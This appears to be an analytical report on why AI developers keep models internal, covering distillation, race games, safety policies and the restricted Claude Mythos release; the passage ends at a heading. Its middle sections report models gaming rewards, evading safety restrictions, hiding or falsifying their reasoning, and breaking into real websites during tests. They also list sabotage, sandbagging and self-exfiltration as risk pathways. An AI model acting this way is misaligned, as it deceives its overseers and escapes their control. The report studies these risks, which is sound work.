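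Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that developers were using their newest internal models to build the next ones, and that the gap between internal and public models was growing. But Patel blamed politics for the slower releases, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a short Chinese news item. In that account, developers were trying to reassure regulators and could keep using the models for research in the meantime. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence that developers are withholding models to benefit their research.

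### When the model can train a cheaper one

A developer can also distil its own model into a smaller one, which loses some of the ability but needs much less chip time. In the invented example, if the small model uses the same chip time per answer as the existing one and customers will pay 1.2 cents per answer, it earns $12 per chip-hour, more than either the existing model or the large one. The developer then sells the small model and keeps the large one unreleased as a teacher for distillation.

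Meta described such an arrangement in April 2025, when it published two Llama 4 models. It had trained one of them, Maverick, partly on the outputs of a much larger model called Behemoth. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, while Maverick used 17 billion. Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Maverick, and Meta later postponed Behemoth's release, reportedly because its engineers were disappointed with the improvement over earlier models. The case therefore doesn't show that Meta held back a good model to make more money.

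The closest example from 2026 is Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company's researchers use it to write software and generate training data. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which models it trained on this data or how much they improved, so outsiders can't tell how much of Model 2's ability customers are already buying through Anthropic's released models.

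### When rivals would copy it

Rivals can distil a model too if they can buy access to it, and they may not need many answers. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and those transcripts actually improve its model at coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting 13 million exchanges, more than a thousand times that number, although an exchange may be shorter than a transcript.

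A developer that prevents copying gains time. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers may fall up to nine months behind. The reasons include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, but nobody has separated their effects.

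The threat of copying is rarely a sufficient reason to withhold a model, because withholding it gives up the sales the developer wants to protect. Anthropic kept selling Claude after accusing MiniMax of copying it. The threat matters more when the developer has another good use for the model. If the model speeds up research and trains the smaller models that the company sells, the developer may lose little revenue by withholding it. Rivals could still distil the smaller models, but they would be copying weaker models than the one withheld.

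### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues asked researchers in August and September 2025 whether developers would release AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees gave a clear answer. Ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. On a looser question, 17 of the 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The table shows how many interviews contained each argument.

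| Expected outcome | Argument | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Computing is limited and worth more in research | 10 |
| Internal use | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Release | Developers need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Release | Governments would step in to prevent secrecy | 7 |
| Release | Some companies depend on sales or value openness | 6 |
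| Release | Outside customers have uses the developer lacks | 4 |
| Release | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

A startup founder argued that people overestimate the chance that developers will keep their models secret. The founder estimated that frontier developers have to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires showing investors growing revenue. A researcher at one such developer expected these companies to trade with the rest of the world because they know much less about every field other than AI. This is a good argument against keeping a model entirely for internal research, though a developer could serve outside customers with a weaker version.

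Some participants thought that a laboratory inside a large technology company could more easily keep a model internal, because its parent company has other income. Google DeepMind, for example, can draw on Google's advertising revenue, while OpenAI has to persuade investors. But a large parent company also has products that a better model would improve. If Google withheld its best model, it would forgo improvements to its search engine as well as subscription fees, so its laboratory may not keep more models internal.

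These answers explain the incentives better than they predict what companies will do. The sample wasn't random, only about 14% of those invited took part, and one author did most of the coding, using Claude to help sort the answers. The number of interviews that contained an argument also doesn't show how many people found it decisive. Still, half of those with a clear view expected secrecy, and within a year Anthropic had disclosed a model that seemed to fit their prediction.

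### Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic revealed two unreleased models in a Risk Report. It described Model 1 as broadly similar to its existing Mythos models and didn't expect to use it widely. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, then the strongest model Anthropic offered to approved organisations. Staff used Model 2 heavily, including for longer tasks it carried out on its own. The company wrote that it did not "currently have plans to release this model externally".

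Anthropic explained to Axios that its research involves training and testing "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. The statement, reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, doesn't mention danger, scarce chips or distillation.

The test results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Such a model is very valuable inside the company, but releasing it would add little revenue because customers can already buy something nearly as good for most purposes. Anthropic would still have to pay for safeguards, testing and customer support.

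Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be highly specialised for internal work. It may also be too dangerous to release, or Anthropic may worry that releasing it would speed up rivals. Neither the report nor the statement to Axios shows which of these reasons mattered. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it says are better at hacking than any of its earlier releases. So the company kept selling more powerful models even though it withheld Model 2, and Model 2's research may have helped it build them.

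### The staff who doubted that release was safe

By November, some employees' concerns extended well beyond a single exploratory model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

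The employees' doubts came partly from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a task and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If a company can't trust a model's behaviour or its written reasoning, it has little basis for calling the model safe.

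An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic added that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow more time for security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the debate is taking place.

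Mills's sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a survey of either company's staff, so "many employees" could mean a large group or a small one. The sources also disagreed about whether researchers could fix the problem. But the employees' fears conflict with the companies' need for revenue, which makes them harder to dismiss as marketing. Some said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

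A company can also profit from a model that no outsider can use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Such results bring publicity and may attract investors and staff. According to Mills, some people want companies to keep frontier models internal and sell products built with them for science or business. Companies would then lose less revenue by withholding a model for safety reasons, but they would also have a commercial reason to keep using models that their own staff consider unsafe.

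### Risks that remain inside the company

Withholding a model removes some risks. Criminals can't use it to plan an attack, and rivals can't buy answers from it to train a model that lacks safeguards. But withholding mostly prevents harm from what people might do with the model, and a model can also cause harm by acting in ways nobody intended.

Staff at a frontier developer may give a model access to the company's code, chips and training data, because it needs them to do useful research. That gives it opportunities that an ordinary customer would never give it. Anthropic's Risk Report describes eight ways in which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could contribute to a catastrophe. Six of them can begin inside the developer. The model could:

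- put too little effort into safety research
- deliberately sabotage that research
- hide flaws in code that a later model could exploit
- corrupt the data used to train later models
- copy itself to outside computers
- keep running secretly on the company's own

The other two involve harm inside rival AI developers and governments. For this kind of risk, Anthropic worries less about outsiders' use of the models than about its own, because it expects outsiders to use them less and with more caution.

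A fault in a withheld model can also reach the public through a different model, even if the developer never releases the first model's weights. If the withheld model writes training data that contains subtle errors or encourages bad behaviour, the next model may learn from it. The developer could then release that model without noticing the problem.

Anthropic argues that it would probably catch a misaligned model before the model caused a catastrophe. It reasons that the model would have to make several attempts, and that staff would notice at least one and respond because the company monitors much of its internal use. Mowshowitz doubts this because of Anthropic's own hacking tests, in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. One of the models involved was unreleased. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old tests after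 similar events at OpenAI. After these incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Customers and independent researchers may notice faults that a developer has missed, but only if they have access to the model. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

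## How does competition change the decision to release?

A developer with no rivals could keep testing a model until it was satisfied, without losing customers. Competition makes waiting riskier because customers may go to whoever releases first. Waiting can also seem pointless if another company is about to release a model with the same dangers. Economists study such choices as games, in which each player's result depends on what the others do.

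### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies have finished similar models, and each can release early or wait for more safety tests. If both wait or both release early, they split the market and earn 5 each. If only one releases early, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. But every early release also costs each company h, through accidents, lawsuits or a loss of public trust in AI. The table shows one company's profit.

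| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 5 | 2 − h |
| Company releases early | 8 − h | 5 − 2h |

If the rival waits, the company earns 8 − h by releasing early and 5 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the company earns 5 − 2h by doing the same and 2 − h by waiting. In both cases, releasing early earns 3 − h more than waiting. The company should therefore release early if h is below 3 and wait if h is above 3, whatever its rival does.

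When h is 2, each company earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release early and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had waited. When h is 4, the dilemma disappears and both wait, because a company that releases alone earns 4 instead of 5.

The threshold of 3 is what a company gains by moving early. That gain could be large for a real developer, since a 60-day delay to GPT-5 might have cost OpenAI as much as $0.9 billion.

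Liability raises the cost of a company's own release. Suppose h is 2, and a new law makes any company that releases early pay another 1.5 in expected damages. Releasing early now costs a company 3.5, so both companies wait, earn 5, and pay no damages.

Shared risk is less of a deterrent than it seems. A company suffers the harm from its rival's release whether or not it releases its own model, so that harm doesn't affect its decision. If h is 2, each company loses 4 when both release, but only 2 of that comes from its own release. Harm to the public isn't included in h unless the company has to pay for it.

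Trust makes no difference in this game, because each company's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. It matters if the first early release does most of the damage. Say the first costs each company 4 and a second adds only 1. A company then earns 5 if both wait, 4 if it releases alone, −2 if only its rival releases, and 0 if both do. It should wait if its rival will wait, and release if its rival will release. If p is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is better when:

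*5p − 2(1 − p) > 4p*

That is true when p is above two-thirds. Two companies that both prefer to wait could still both release early, just because neither is confident enough that the other will wait.

This way of calculating comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper treats safety as a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all companies took care but each expects to gain by taking less. Its "responsible development" covers testing, abandoning unsafe projects and being willing to delay a release. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals, gains a lot when everyone cooperates, loses a lot when nobody does, loses little by cooperating alone, or gains little by taking advantage of a cautious rival.

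Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but they don't generally race to cut safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large disaster could cost more than the developer can pay.

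### Racing to build and racing to release

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which covers how carefully teams build a system but not whether they release it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

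If no team knows its own ability or anyone else's, each chooses:

*safety = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1*

Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
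|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has more reason to cut safety. A small cut improves a team's chances of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the cut causes a disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more rivals.

Knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's ability. The leader can then take only as much care as its lead allows, because if it takes more, the second team can win by cutting its own safety.

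*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, firms would expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

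More money for each firm always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk when the number of firms is below the same critical number, because they spend some of it on safety, but above that number it raises the risk. So Anthropic's large cash reserves could make it more careful or more reckless, depending on how many serious rivals it has. This is again a model of development, and nobody has measured the critical number for real companies.

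*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of release. In its model, two firms already have a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release it now, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe, or spend one period testing it privately, which may miss a danger. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters, provided its technology turns out to be safe.

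An invented example follows their rules. A safe model earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs 400 in liability. The two firms' models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 25% chance that they are unsafe, and one period of testing always reveals which. If both firms release at once, they share the profit or the liability equally. The table gives each firm's expected profit over two periods.

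| | First firm keeps 80% of the market | First firm keeps 90% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 37.5 each | 37.5 each |
| One releases early | 35 for it, 15 for its rival | 42.5 for it, 7.5 for its rival |
| Both release early | 25 each | 25 each |

At 90%, each firm gains by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and earn less than if both had waited. At 80%, a firm gains by releasing early only if its rival does too. Choi and colleagues call this second kind of race "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out.

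Competition can also make firms too slow to release. If tests are poor and two firms' technologies are similar, each may wait for the other to release first and discover the dangers at its own expense. This seems less likely for frontier models at present, because being first is worth a lot and many dangers take longer to show up than the few months between launches. Still, a developer that is behind can see how the leader's model fails.

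In the model, a single developer collects only part of the benefit from its product, so making it pay for all the harm to society would make it too cautious. Its share of the liability should match its share of the benefit. If customers gain twice as much as the developer earns, the developer should be liable for a third of the total harm. With two firms, even the right liability may not prevent a race, and policymakers would also have to reduce the advantage of being first.

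*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar race to deploy AGI. In the worst part of it, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a net loss. High enough liability, or an agreement to share the winner's prize, would stop them. But if a catastrophe destroys the courts, they can't collect damages afterward, so liability has to deter firms beforehand.

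All these conclusions depend on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage, but note that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the first one. Evidence from the AI industry is mixed. ChatGPT's early launch gave OpenAI hundreds of millions of users. But by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported higher revenue, although the two companies count some sales differently.

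### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

Some critics say the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other side stops. But if the AI could end human control of the world, a company that kept racing after its rival stopped would be risking its own destruction for a gain it didn't need.

Suppose that winning the race is worth W, a disaster costs D, and the chance of disaster is p. If the rival has stopped, building the AI is worth (1 − p)W − pD, and stopping is worth zero. Stopping is therefore better when:

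*p > W ÷ (W + D)*

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, stopping is better than building once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if the disaster is 99 times as bad. A company would still want to build if its rival were building, since it would face the danger anyway and might as well try to win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if the other seems likely to leave. An agreement to stop could hold without punishments if each side could check that the other was complying.

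One reply is that it is hard to check what a rival is doing. A company can hide a training run, and if neither side trusts the other, a stag hunt ends in the same race as a prisoner's dilemma. Another reply is that the people in charge may not accept the assumed risks and payoffs. An executive may think that a disaster is very unlikely if their own company builds the AI, or may value winning enormously, for instance because they hope AI will cure ageing within their lifetime. Either view could turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

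The critics have a good argument about an AI that could cause a global catastrophe, but it applies less well to most releases. A frontier model that helps criminals hack a few companies harms the public, but its developer may lose only a small part of what it gains by launching early, as in the game with h below 3. A release is also much easier to observe than a training run, so trust may be a smaller obstacle and profit a larger one. Even for a release, a small change in the value of being first can turn one kind of game into the other, as it does between 80% and 90% in the example based on Choi and colleagues.

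### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and asked them to act as competing technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more that round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

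The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to take fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. That comparison is weak because the researchers added the group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others.

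The clearest pattern, found in analyses that weren't planned in advance, was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the calculation, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65–70%. In the statistical model planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

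The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

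The rules also gave players a strong reason to take risks. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a player who did the same would tie and earn 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback would be only 10%, and the player's expected earnings would rise to about 99. Real developers seldom win or lose an entire market by half a step. They also have boards, regulators and reputations, and their mistakes can hurt other people, which couldn't happen in the game. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits. The experiment gives some reason to think that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to another, but it provides little evidence about how a company would decide on a release.

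### The first Claude

Anthropic's first Claude is the best-known case of a developer holding back a model because of competition. In the summer of 2022, the company had just trained a chatbot far more powerful than any Amodei had seen. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune but worried about the consequences. Anthropic kept the model for internal safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

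Amodei has compared the choice to release or withhold a model to a prisoner's dilemma in which the market rewards companies that take risks. In a podcast interview covered by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said Anthropic had feared that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time for safety work. He called the decision to withhold it "very commercially expensive".

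If this account is right, Anthropic was the company in the game that waited while its rival released, and it earned 2 instead of 8. Its restraint may have delayed the race by a few months but didn't prevent it. Nobody knows how much Anthropic lost by waiting, because a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users. ChatGPT also succeeded as a free, simple product, which Anthropic might not have built.

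The account comes from Amodei, who has a commercial interest in a reputation for caution. Tech Newsday published its report on the interview on 25 February 2026, the day after Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made that promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a collective action problem as the company's main reason for the change. If Anthropic paused and others didn't, less careful developers could take the lead. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's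 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that "other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

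The two lists can differ widely. One threshold covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. For its own models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic can therefore follow its policy without meeting the standard it considers necessary to keep the risk low.

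Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also says that this hasn't happened yet, which means it weakened its promise in anticipation of that situation. In April 2026 it added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause, but the sentence doesn't commit it to doing so.

Clauses like these are older than the new policy. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic already said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce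 it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Under a promise OpenAI made in 2018, however, a rival's progress would have been a reason to slow down. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful, safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first.

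In the version of the game where trust matters, a company that promises to wait if its rivals do gives them a reason to wait too, and limits its own losses if they don't. But under these clauses the company itself decides whether its rivals are being careful, and it would profit from deciding that they aren't. OpenAI's conditions make that discretion harder to abuse than a general statement that safeguards may depend on others would. Even so, if each developer promises only to be a little safer than its least careful rival, one reckless company can lower the standard for all of them.

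### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Companies that say they can't slow down alone may still want a rule that slows everyone down. Semafor reports that in early 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, both suggested that no AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

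A delay costs each developer much less when it applies to all of them. If OpenAI's rivals had also held back their next models for 60 days, the delay to GPT-5 would have cost it about $33 million by the earlier estimate, instead of as much as $0.9 billion. Amodei's waiting period would cost less in sales than a delayed release, because it restricts research, so a company could keep selling models.

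The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues helps explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep racing. A firm can want a slower race and still do best by moving fast until a rule exists. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for regulation "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", since common rules would reduce the pressure on the firms themselves.

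The same model gives a reason to think that one company can make a difference by acting alone. If a firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, because they don't need to rush as much to keep up. Anthropic's policy assumes roughly the opposite, that rivals would carry on and take the lead. Nobody has tested either prediction on frontier developers. A test would require a company to make a public promise that it couldn't easily withdraw, and in February Anthropic dropped the closest thing it had to such a promise.

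## Why was Claude Mythos Preview held back?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Its staff had by then been using the model for six weeks. Sceptics suspected other reasons, because the model was expensive to run, Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention. Danger, cost and publicity were all reasons to hold the model back, so we can't tell from the decision alone which of them mattered, and the dates and details are more informative.

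### From the leak to the public version

The public first learned about the model when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft Anthropic blog post. Anthropic warned in it that the model "presages an upcoming wave of models" that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic also called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was "very expensive" to serve. The Information's *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch* reports that Anthropic planned to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic had therefore described both the danger and the cost before anyone accused it of using one to hide the other.

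On 7 April, Anthropic announced the restricted release in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

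On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* describes it as built on the same architecture as the restricted Mythos system. When a user asks something risky about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Mythos Preview itself never had a general release, so Anthropic kept to the wording of its April statement, but the public could use a model of the same class 63 days after the announcement.

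Amodei later described a longer delay. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer, including holding back Mythos-class models from February until June. That period includes the testing that any developer does before a launch, so the extra delay was probably shorter.

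### How dangerous was the model?

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. Willison (2026) looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

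An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. Anthropic tested whether its models could write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had already repaired. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This is stronger evidence of danger than the number of flaws Mythos Preview found. It also further weakens the evidence from the experiment with small open-weight models, because analysing a flaw is much easier than building an attack.

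Anthropic ran the Firefox test itself, but outsiders also found a large improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla had little reason to inflate the number, since it had to write the fixes.

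The model overrated the severity of many flaws it found. It rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Glasswing's public record, describes a small group of findings with much worse results, which included three false alarms, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

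The ability was real, but that doesn't prove it was the reason Anthropic held the model back. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. The company made the decision outside its published rules, so outsiders had no threshold to check it against.

Anthropic also changed that judgement quickly. On 22 May, it wrote that "no company—including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. On 2 June, it wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 on 9 June.

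Anthropic may have been close to finishing its safeguards, or it may have accepted cruder ones than it had wanted. In June it said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Fable 5 partly avoids this problem by passing risky requests to a weaker model, which inconveniences some honest users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran without such a handover. This shows that the safeguards did not interrupt most customers, but it does not measure how many attackers they stopped.

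### Was it too expensive to serve?

Anthropic was short of computing capacity in April. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and its services were failing more often. Releasing a large new model would have made the shortage worse.

The day after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI pointed this out in a memo to its investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* gives OpenAI's estimates of both companies' capacity, in gigawatts of electrical power.

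| | OpenAI | Anthropic (OpenAI's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| End of 2026 | – | 3 to 4 |
| End of 2027 | – | 7 to 8 |
| 2030 | 30 (planned) | – |

On these figures, Anthropic's capacity would take a year to double or triple, while its sales had more than tripled in just over three months. But the estimate is weak evidence, because a rival company wrote it for its own investors.

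In its memo to investors, OpenAI repeated a commentator's inference about why Mythos was held back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) connects the memo to the Mythos announcement, and the longer version in The Edge Singapore shows that OpenAI cited Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery. Thompson had suggested that limited computing might have influenced the decision. A news story about the memo therefore shouldn't count as a second source for that claim.

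Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic said safety was its only reason for the restriction. But Amodei was open about the shortage of computing capacity. Parekh reports that he told a conference before Fable 5's June release that growth had been "too hard to handle", and that Anthropic announced a deal for all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Fable 5 therefore came out after the company had both found more chips and built new safeguards.

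Even so, Anthropic had chips it could have used to serve Mythos in April. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company could have moved some computing power from research to Mythos. It could also have offered the model to everyone at the high price it had already set for its partners.

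Anthropic chose users by the software they maintained and gave them as much as $100 million of free usage, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the listed price. It would hardly have given away so much if its only problem had been a lack of chips.

Either cheaper computing or competition could explain Anthropic's price cuts later in the year, but neither explanation would show what limited the company in April.

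### What did Anthropic gain from the publicity?

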